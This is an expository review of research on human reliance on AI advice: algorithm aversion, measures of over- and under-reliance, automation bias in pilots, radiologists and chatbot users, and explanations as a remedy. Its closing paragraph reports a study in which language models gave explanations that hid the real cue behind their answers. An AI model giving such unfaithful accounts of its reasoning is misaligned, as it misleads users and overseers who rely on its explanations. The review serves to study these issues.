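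The decline could reflect better AI, greater familiarity with it, or a change in the products researchers studied. We can't tell which from Qin's analysis, because none of the studies it lists appeared after 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. The two meta-analyses also have conflicting results on robots. Qin and colleagues found that people favoured AI more when it was a physical robot, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots. Their samples covered different kinds of studies, so a company deciding whether to give its AI a body can't safely rely on either average. Zehnle and colleagues have published their data and invite other researchers to add new results, which should help show whether aversion has continued to fall.

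### Blame and professional identity

People may also worry about being blamed if they follow an algorithm's advice and it is wrong. A doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion can share responsibility with that colleague, but can't share it with a program in the same way. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Victoria Shaffer and others, in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person.

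Ignoring an AI can also be risky. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to act as jurors in a case where a doctor's treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants were more lenient towards a doctor who followed its advice than towards one who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected its advice. Fear of blame could therefore make doctors more willing to follow AI advice, especially when it agrees with standard care.

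A professional may also resist because the AI does something she considers central to her job. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In the 2015 studies, people seemed less willing to bet on the model when it would replace their own forecasts than when it would replace someone else's. Qin and colleagues found that people favoured AI more in countries with low unemployment. Lu, a co-author, suggests in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people who fear losing their jobs to AI are less likely to embrace it. But countries with low unemployment differ from others in many ways. Logg's security professionals don't support this explanation either, because they discounted advice from people as well as from the algorithm. They may have been protecting their status as forecasters, or just too sure of their own answers.

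### Seeing good advice

Seeing an AI perform doesn't always make people less willing to use it. In 2023 Christian Terwiesch and colleagues at the Wharton School compared GPT-4's answers to ethical dilemmas with those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an advice column on ethics for the *New York Times*. Online participants, business students and a panel of experts found the two sets of answers about equally useful. Knowledge at Wharton reports that most people wouldn't choose a computer for ethical advice, although seeing good examples improves their attitudes.

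In the 2015 forecasting studies, seeing the model perform had the opposite effect. One possible reason is that people expected near-perfect forecasts from a statistical model but little from a machine that gives ethical advice, so the forecasts disappointed them and the ethical advice pleasantly surprised them. Participants could also measure the forecasting model's errors exactly. People can tell whether advice about a family quarrel is thoughtful, but they may never find out whether it was wrong, because an ethical dilemma has no answer to check the advice against.

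## Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

When a question has a right answer, researchers can check whether people follow AI advice when they should. Suppose several radiologists and a model classify the same 100 chest X-rays as diseased or clear. Each radiologist alone is right on 60, and the model on 80. The radiologist and the model are both right on 48, only the model is right on 32, only the radiologist is right on 12, and both are wrong on 8. Because there are only two possible answers, they agree on the 56 X-rays where both are right or both are wrong, and disagree on the other 44. After seeing the model's answers, each radiologist may change her own.

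| How the radiologist responds | Final answers that match the model's | Switches to the model's answer | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 56 | 0 | 60 |
| Always adopts the model's answer | 100 | 44 | 80 |
| Switches in 28 disagreements at random | 84 | 28 | about 73 |
| Switches in 24 of the 32 where the model is right and 4 of the 12 where it is wrong | 84 | 28 | 80 |
| Switches only where the model is right | 88 | 32 | 92 |

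Some agreement with the model is coincidental, here on 56 X-rays. Counting switches excludes these cases but doesn't show whether the switches were good ones. The radiologist who switches at random and the one who switches selectively both switch 28 times, but the selective one gets about seven more X-rays right.

Final accuracy can also hide differences in reliance. The selective radiologist and the one who always adopts the model's answer both score 80. But the second makes exactly the model's mistakes, so a hospital would get the same results without her. The selective radiologist corrects 8 of the model's errors and would score 88 if she also accepted its advice whenever it was right. She would score 92 if she chose the right answer whenever either she or the model had it, because both are wrong in the other 8 cases.

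In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported accuracy, eight reported agreement and eight reported switching, usually alongside more specific measures.

### Eight possible outcomes

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis describe three ways of labelling them. Ten of the studies used the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues introduced in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Two used the dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023 to describe whether the AI's influence helps or harms.

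| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
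| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view counts mistakes that people would have made anyway as over-reliance on the advice. Under this view, the radiologist who never switches over-relies on the model 8 times. The appropriateness view leaves out all cases where the person's first answer matches the advice. Schemmer and colleagues reason that if someone keeps an answer the AI has confirmed, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves, and if they abandon it, they relied on neither.

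The dominance view keeps all eight outcomes, but its terms can be confusing. "Over-reliance" here means any switch to the AI's answer, so a corrected mistake counts as "beneficial over-reliance". Elsewhere the word almost always means following wrong advice.

Even studies that agree on that meaning can report very different figures. The selective radiologist ends up with the model's answer on 12 of the 20 X-rays the model gets wrong, an over-reliance rate of 60%. If we count only the 12 of those 20 that she had right at first, the advice misled her on 4, or 33%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides those 4 by all 44 disagreements, which gives 9%. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates from two papers therefore needs to check the denominators.

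### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues use two measures, one for each kind of disagreement:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to right advice / all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a right answer despite wrong advice / all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

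The radiologist who always adopts the model's answer has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0. The one who never switches has values of 0 and 1. The selective radiologist has a relative AI reliance of 24/32 = 0.75 and a relative self-reliance of 8/12 = 0.67, so the two measures distinguish her from the first radiologist even though both score 80.

Reading the measures together helps show whether someone can tell right advice from wrong. Someone who can't will switch equally often in both kinds of disagreement, so her two values will add up to 1. The radiologist who switches at random has values of about 0.64 and 0.36. The selective radiologist's values add up to 1.42, which shows that she has some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

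This check changes the interpretation of Schemmer's own experiment. Two hundred people recruited online judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict on each, and answered again. Among those who saw the verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. They therefore switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but a general reluctance to switch would produce the same figures.

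The measures can also rest on few cases. The selective radiologist's relative self-reliance depends on 12 X-rays out of 100, so one different decision would move it by eight percentage points. Researchers can include more cases where the AI is wrong, but that makes the AI less useful. Schemmer's AI was right on 86% of reviews in general but only half of those in the experiment, so participants lost little by ignoring it.

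Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. The selective radiologist narrowly fails this standard because she only equals the model's 80, though one more good switch would be enough to meet it.

### Following more advice and making better decisions

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) separates how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. In its example, an AI makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven. If she follows the seven right ones and rejects the other three, all ten of her decisions are right. If she follows the three wrong ones and four of the right ones, only four of her decisions are right. The same amount of reliance can therefore result in accuracy from 40% to 100%.

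Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in judgement. If an AI advising on a choice between two options is right 70% of the time, a person who can't tell which recommendations are right and follows 70% of them will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If a new interface leads her to follow 90%, her accuracy rises to 66%, although she is no better at spotting errors. The same increase in reliance would lower her accuracy from 46% to 42% on an unfamiliar group of patients for whom the AI was right only 40% of the time.

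The more accurate an AI is, the fewer of its recommendations a person can override and still outperform it. Out of 100 recommendations from an AI that is right 90% of the time, only ten are wrong. Someone who overrides 20 must override at least ten right ones, so she can't do better than the AI alone. Schoeffer and colleagues give the general rule that a person must follow more than 2*a* − 100% of the recommendations to beat an AI with accuracy *a*. This threshold is 80% in the example above and 40% for an AI with an accuracy of 70%. A person who exceeds the threshold can beat the AI but won't necessarily do so.

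### Judging reliance without hindsight

It can be reasonable to follow advice that turns out to be wrong. If a model reads about 95% of a certain kind of X-ray correctly and a radiologist reads about 60% correctly, she should usually follow the model, although it will occasionally mislead her. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who doesn't know the right answer either. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and knows how often the person and the AI are right in similar cases.

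Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she chooses the AI's answer. She over-relies if her level is above the ideal decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is below. The selective radiologist's level is 28/44, or 64%. To find out what her errors cost, the method compares four scores:

1. The baseline is the better of the person alone and the AI alone, here 80.
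2. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. If the X-rays contain enough information to identify every disagreement in which the model is wrong, it is 92.
3. The third score is the best possible with the person's own reliance level. If all 28 of her switches went to right advice, she would score 48 + 28 + 12 = 88.
4. The last is her actual score, 80.

Combining a radiologist's judgement with the model's could add at most 12 points, the gap between the benchmark and the baseline. The selective radiologist's reliance loss, from following the model too rarely, is (92 − 88)/12 = 0.33. Her discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases, is (88 − 80)/12 = 0.67. She would gain more from learning when the model fails than from following it more often.

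For the radiologist who always adopts the model's answer, the losses are 1 and 0. The second loss is 0 because she switches in every disagreement and so never chooses which cases to switch in, not because she can tell good advice from bad.

A benchmark of 92 is often unrealistic. Suppose the only clue to the model's reliability is whether the patient was standing or in bed. When the model and the radiologist disagree, the model is right on 28 of 30 standing X-rays and 4 of 14 bedside ones. The ideal decision-maker follows the model on the standing X-rays and keeps the radiologist's answer on the bedside ones, scoring 48 + 28 + 10 = 86. They follow wrong advice twice and reject right advice four times, so relative AI reliance is 0.88 and relative self-reliance is 0.83. Values below 1 therefore don't prove that anyone reasoned badly.

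Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments and in each found sources of loss that the original interpretation hadn't accounted for. The benchmark is hard to establish. Researchers have to know how often people and the AI are right in each kind of case, which takes many answers, and decide which clues a person could have used.

### Who takes part, and in what tasks

Good measures can't make up for an unrepresentative experiment. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were crowd workers or other lay people doing tasks such as identifying birds, solving mazes and judging hotel reviews. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, similarly conclude that human-computer interaction research largely overlooks realistic decision-making.

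The people in Schemmer's experiment judged about 55% of the reviews correctly before seeing the advice, when guessing would have given 50%, so the results may not apply to specialists. They also had little to lose, since they earned 12 cents for each right answer.

Seven of the 22 studies also simulated the AI, which let the researchers decide when it would be wrong. A real model's errors usually follow a pattern that a regular user can learn, such as poor performance on bedside X-rays, whereas errors placed at random do not. And most experiments treat each decision separately, so they couldn't show such learning if it happened.

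More of the studies measured over-reliance (13) than under-reliance (8), so researchers are more likely to find over-reliance. The measures also work only when there is a clear right answer. If a chatbot tells a tenant the correct law but the wrong deadline, following its advice is partly right and partly wrong. Raees and Papangelis note that measures for generative AI are still largely undeveloped.

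### Four studies of clinicians

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies that used a judge-advisor design. It gives a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although the four groups it describes add up to 314 people. Twelve radiologists checked 120 MRI scans for knee injuries, 21 medical professionals read 20 ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on 12 X-rays. The largest group, 274 endoscopy specialists and trainees, assessed up to 90 short videos each and made most of the decisions.

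Participants' final answers matched the AI's 79% of the time, but they changed their first answers only 8% of the time, so most of the agreement existed before they saw any advice.

The paper's figures imply that clinicians accepted correct advice roughly a third of the time when their own answer was wrong (relative AI reliance), and kept their own correct answer just over 80% of the time when the advice was wrong (relative self-reliance). They were therefore about twice as likely to switch to right advice as to wrong advice, whereas the people judging hotel reviews were about equally likely to switch to either. The clinicians' main failing was under-reliance, which many of the laboratory studies didn't measure.

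The knee radiologists resisted the AI's advice most, changing only 6% of their answers and rejecting right advice far more often than they accepted it. Alone, they were right 79% of the time, and the simulated AI was right 80%. When two equally accurate readers disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is right in about half of those disagreements, so keeping one's own answer makes little difference to accuracy on average. Campagner and colleagues suggest making the radiologists more aware of what the technology can do, but the radiologists could have improved much only by working out which disagreements the AI was right about.

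Participants in the ECG study had more to gain from the advice, since they were right 56% of the time alone and the AI was right 70% of the time. Novices who received the advice without explanations changed about a quarter of their answers, always to the AI's answer. The more experienced readers changed fewer than 10%.

Campagner and colleagues also propose a single score for appropriate reliance. Advice that confirms a right answer counts towards the score only if the clinician becomes more confident. This captures an effect that Schemmer's measures leave out, but it lowers the score of people who were already sure. A radiologist who gives the right answer with full confidence before seeing the advice cannot report more confidence afterwards. This may partly explain why the knee radiologists scored only 0.28, compared with about 0.5 in the other studies.

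In these studies, clinicians filled in online questionnaires about real past cases rather than being observed at work, and three of the four AI systems were simulated. The paper also compares many subgroups without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences between them are probably due to chance.

### Whether the first answer affects the second

All four clinical studies asked for a first answer before showing the AI's advice, as did 20 of the 22 studies in the review. Without a first answer, researchers can't calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance. But asking for one may change the behaviour they want to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer. A radiologist who has just recorded "clear", for example, may be reluctant to contradict herself. Having to answer also makes her examine the image before the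 AI can direct her attention.

Both effects would make over-reliance look rarer than it is when people see the advice immediately. Anchoring would also make under-reliance look more common. The two effects might explain some of the clinicians' reluctance to switch. Schoeffer and colleagues don't estimate the size of the anchoring effect.

Researchers could avoid the problem by randomly assigning radiologists to work alone or to see the advice from the start. Suppose the model wrongly flags a healthy lung. If 80% of the radiologists working alone call the lung clear, but only 65% of those who see the advice do, the advice misled about 15 in every 100, or more if it also led some to correct a mistake. This measures the average effect of the advice without asking anyone for two answers, but it can't show whose answers the advice changed.

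The two-step design is realistic for a hospital that makes readers record an opinion before seeing the software's output, but many other decisions have no such step. Someone who asks a chatbot before thinking about the question has no first answer to defend, and may follow wrong advice more often than participants in most of these experiments did.

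## Over-reliance on AI advice

People were following wrong advice from machines long before chatbots existed. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called this "misuse" of automation and distinguished it from "disuse", or neglect. They also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate part of a job without considering the effect on the people who do the rest.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

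Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say they often arise because designers overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose a warning sounds in 99% of engine fires and in 1% of flights without a fire, and one flight in 10,000 has a fire. In a million flights, the warning will sound for 99 of the 100 fires and on 9,999 other flights. Only about one warning in a hundred is real, so crews who learn to ignore the warning will nearly always be right.

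### Errors of omission and commission

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that Aviation Today (2000) called the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes how eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

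There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six, which allowed the researchers to count two kinds of error:

- An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events.
- An error of commission is following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. Students followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

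Yet students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The aid's benefit on the 88 events it handled correctly outweighed the errors it caused on the other 12.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who also tested airline pilots in a simulator, found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so some may have believed they had checked the alert.

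### Why people follow wrong advice

Checking takes effort, and Skitka's group argued that most people avoid effort when they can. An eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives this some support. When the AI failed to flag cancers, radiologists looked at them less, and the median share they detected fell from 71% to 39%. But laziness is probably too simple an explanation. The students Skitka's group tested reported trying equally hard with and without the aid, and those who had it were no better at the joystick task, so they did not seem to put the attention they saved into steering.

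People can also anchor on advice, starting from the suggestion and adjusting too little. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels on 20 brain scans, with and without an AI's marks. When the AI marked something harmless, the number of "unremarkable" ratings from inexperienced readers fell from 19 out of 30 to 7. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 19. Anchoring could explain the drop, but so could readers sensibly treating the mark as evidence.

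An answer may seem right because it reads well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Fluent language isn't necessary for automation bias, since people also showed it with Skitka's aid, which gave only alerts and instructions.

People may also feel that they share responsibility with a computer. They often put in less effort in a group than alone, and they may treat the computer as another member of the group. Skitka's students made more errors of both kinds if they agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility", but they answered this question after the task, so they may just have been describing what they had done. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs of students made about as many errors as 48 students working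 alone. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors.

These causes would call for different remedies. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because it encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures that don't address every cause. For example, a radiologist with a realistic view of the AI's accuracy might still miss a tumour because the AI's marks drew her eye to another part of the image.

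### Doctors shown wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

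| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the radiologists from over-relying on the advice. When the suggested rating was too high, inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow it than either of the more experienced groups.

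The study shows that the suggestions had a strong influence, but not how much harm the wrong ones did, because it didn't test reading without AI. The researchers acknowledged this, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If a radiologist would score 60% alone, 80% with right suggestions and 20% with wrong ones, the gap between the two columns would be 60 points, but the wrong suggestions would have lowered her score by 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the AI was simulated and that the results can't be applied directly to practice.

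Physicians are also vulnerable to wrong advice from language models. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

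Three physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% in the group given unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group given some recommendations with errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The participants' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the differences on those cases were about twice as large.

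Every physician in the trial had received the training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that it wasn't enough. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it is unclear whether the physicians who saw the errors did worse than they would have alone, or gained enough on the other three cases to make up for the errors.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) included participants who had no AI. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

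Participants with access to AI could consult GPT-4o, another older model, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions randomly made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one to each question, with a short explanation.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 participants. Those without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with access to it scored 71.0% on questions where its answer was right, about 25 points higher, and 31.5% where it was wrong, about 14 points lower. They consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

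The last figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Comparing them with the group that had no chatbot avoids this problem. If the chatbot's wrong answers affected only the 53% of questions on which people consulted it, they lowered accuracy on those questions by about 27 percentage points (14.3 / 0.53).

Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%. Confidence didn't fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers. However, people were overconfident even without the chatbot, with confidence exceeding accuracy by about 20 points without it and 26 with it.

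Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They count a case as surrender when someone consults the chatbot and gives its wrong answer, which happened in 73% of the cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. But this measure can't distinguish someone who copied the answer from someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

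#### Time pressure, incentives and personal traits

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. On a question without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. It didn't make people consult the chatbot more, and they followed its wrong answers about as often (72%, against 75% without a limit). Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure scored 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Correct advice can therefore more than make up for a lack of time, but wrong advice lowers accuracy further.

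In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they hadn't become more suspicious of its advice in general.

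But wrong advice lowered accuracy more with the incentives and feedback, by about 19 percentage points compared with about 12 without them. Accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5% where the chatbot was wrong, but from 42.4% to 64.2% on questions without the chatbot. People had become better at the questions, so they had more right answers to lose. The effect of the money also can't be separated from that of the feedback, which showed people how unreliable the chatbot was.

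Across the three experiments, people's accuracy depended more on the quality of the advice if they trusted AI more, and less if they enjoyed effortful thinking or did well on a short intelligence test. These are correlations, and the one with test scores is partly what one would expect if people use advice sensibly, since those who find the questions hard have more to gain from a chatbot that might be right.

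### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer, but most of these studies didn't measure whether they did. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them.

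Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately made the advice wrong by choosing details that online text seldom mentions and using Step 3.5 Flash, a weaker model that got them wrong almost every time. From the second experiment on, participants saw wrong answers the model had given earlier. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

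| Experiment | Participants | Unpaid, without AI | Unpaid, with AI | Paid, without AI | Paid, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot | 314 | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b: recorded answers | 310 | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2: payment, confidence ratings | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: payment, with reminders | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice always displayed | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

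In the first four experiments, people chose whether to consult the AI. In the last, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, and the effect was about the same.

Some people with AI must have given up answers that they knew or could have guessed. In the unpaid groups of the last three experiments, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, while people without it answered 27.5% correctly. Yet in the second experiment, people with AI were more confident. Average confidence among unpaid people was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it. Among paid people, it was 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without it.

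Payment made people consult the AI a little less, on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in the second experiment and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the third. When AI was available, payment also raised the share of right answers, for example from 7% to 14% in the last experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no sign of this. In the third experiment, payment made people decline somewhat more often, by similar amounts with and without AI, but people with AI still declined far less often than people without it.

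Following the AI cost paid participants money. In the second experiment, participants with AI were right 17% of the time and wrong about 81%, and lost an average of 6.4 cents per question, compared with about 1.3 cents for those without it. Under the payment rules, answering made money on average only if a participant was more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with AI reported enough confidence to justify answering, so their main mistake was believing the advice.

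### Whether following the AI is reasonable

The main objection to these experiments is that they may penalise people for a sensible habit. It has five steps:

1. An AI is usually right, and right more often than the user would be alone.
2. The user can't tell which answers are wrong without checking them.
3. Checking usually costs more than the errors it would prevent.
4. The user should therefore follow the advice without checking, and accept that it will occasionally be wrong.
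5. Experimenters supply wrong advice much more often than an ordinary AI would, and participants don't know this. The experiments therefore overstate the harm that the same habit does in everyday life.

The third step depends on a comparison. Checking is worthwhile if:

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of acting on it > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes three minutes and catches every error, and acting on a wrong answer wastes an hour. If a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, checking saves an average of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 minutes, which is less than the three minutes it takes. If the chatbot is wrong half the time, checking saves an average of 30 minutes. Someone used to the first chatbot has little reason to expect an experiment to use the second.

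Shaw and Nave's figures support the objection. If people used a more accurate chatbot in the same way, their accuracy would be 71.0% on the questions it got right and 31.5% on the rest. Access would then improve their overall accuracy whenever the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, people would score 69%, compared with 45.8% without it. In the experiment, where half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people with access averaged 51%.

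Marcoccia's questions were also much easier for newer models. Of the six examples the paper prints, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered five acceptably. Anyone who copied those answers would have scored 83% and had little reason to say "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues agree that following AI is usually rational, and say they made the advice wrong so that nobody could explain the results as sensible delegation. But the advice being wrong doesn't mean participants had reason to suspect it. It remains untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

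One reply is that the second step is often false. Skitka's students had gauges on the same screen as the aid and knew that the gauges were always right. The pilots said that a single alert wasn't enough. In the bat-and-ball question, anyone can check the tempting answer of 10 cents in seconds, because a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20 together. Very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, so the mammograms must have contained some evidence against it.

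In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people detected more wrong answers when they had money at stake and received feedback. But this is also consistent with the objection, because unpaid participants had little reason to check the answers carefully. The radiologists were rating old mammograms, so their mistakes put no patients at risk. They might check more carefully in a clinic, or less carefully on a busy day.

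Planted errors do exaggerate how often people receive wrong advice, as argued in the fifth step, but not necessarily how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it. If wrong answers lower accuracy by 14 points in the cases where they appear, and make up 5% of all answers, they lower it by 0.7 points overall. But people may check less when errors are rarer, which would make each error more likely to go unnoticed than in the experiment.

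Relying on AI advice can be reasonable for one user but a problem for an organisation. A hospital may employ a radiologist partly to catch the AI's rare mistakes, and it loses that protection if she stops looking for them. If many hospitals use the same model, they may all make the same mistake. Calculating what is reasonable for one user also leaves out any loss of skill from years of following advice.

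The objection therefore holds against the claim that these experiments show AI makes people less accurate in general. It is much weaker where people followed the advice despite having good evidence against it, as many of the students and pilots did.

### Rejecting good advice

Operators often under-use automated aids as well as relying on them too much, as Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted in *A Framework of Automation Use*. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and the rejection of useful information from algorithms.

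Over-reliance and under-reliance can appear in the same experiment. Dratsch's radiologists misrated about a fifth of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was right. Under-reliance was also the main failing in the four studies of clinicians described earlier, and the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment underweighted the AI's predictions.

Whether ignoring an AI counts as under-reliance depends on how good the AI is. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never. Without time pressure, they answered 51.5% of questions correctly. Regular users scored 80.0% when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, an average of about 50%, so neither group had an advantage. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time and regular users had behaved the same way, they would have scored 77%, about 25 points more than the people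 who ignored it.

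## Whether explanations and forced reflection reduce over-reliance

People often follow wrong advice because they can't tell that it is wrong, so developers try to help them by showing the AI's reasons. A radiologist who learns that a model diagnosed a collapsed lung from a chest drain, for example, knows to judge the lung for herself. The argument that explanations reduce over-reliance has four premises:

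1. The explanation reflects the model's real reasons.
2. The person reads it.
3. It reveals when the answer is wrong.
4. The person then rejects the wrong answer.

One kind of explanation, feature weights, shows how much each piece of information raised or lowered a prediction. Suppose the average loan applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, and a model gives one applicant 45%. A popular method called SHAP might attribute +15 points to her income and −30 to her lack of credit history, which together account for the 15-point difference. For text, software usually highlights the most influential words.

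Other systems explain by example. An X-ray model might display three earlier images it treats as similar, with their confirmed diagnoses. Still others give reasons for their answer in ordinary language. A chatbot might write that a hotel review is probably fake because it praises everything and mentions no particular room or date.

### Testing the premises

Many explanations only roughly reflect a model's reasons. SHAP approximates a complicated model after the fact. Language models write fluent reasons that may not match the process that produced the answer, as *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by giving models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern.

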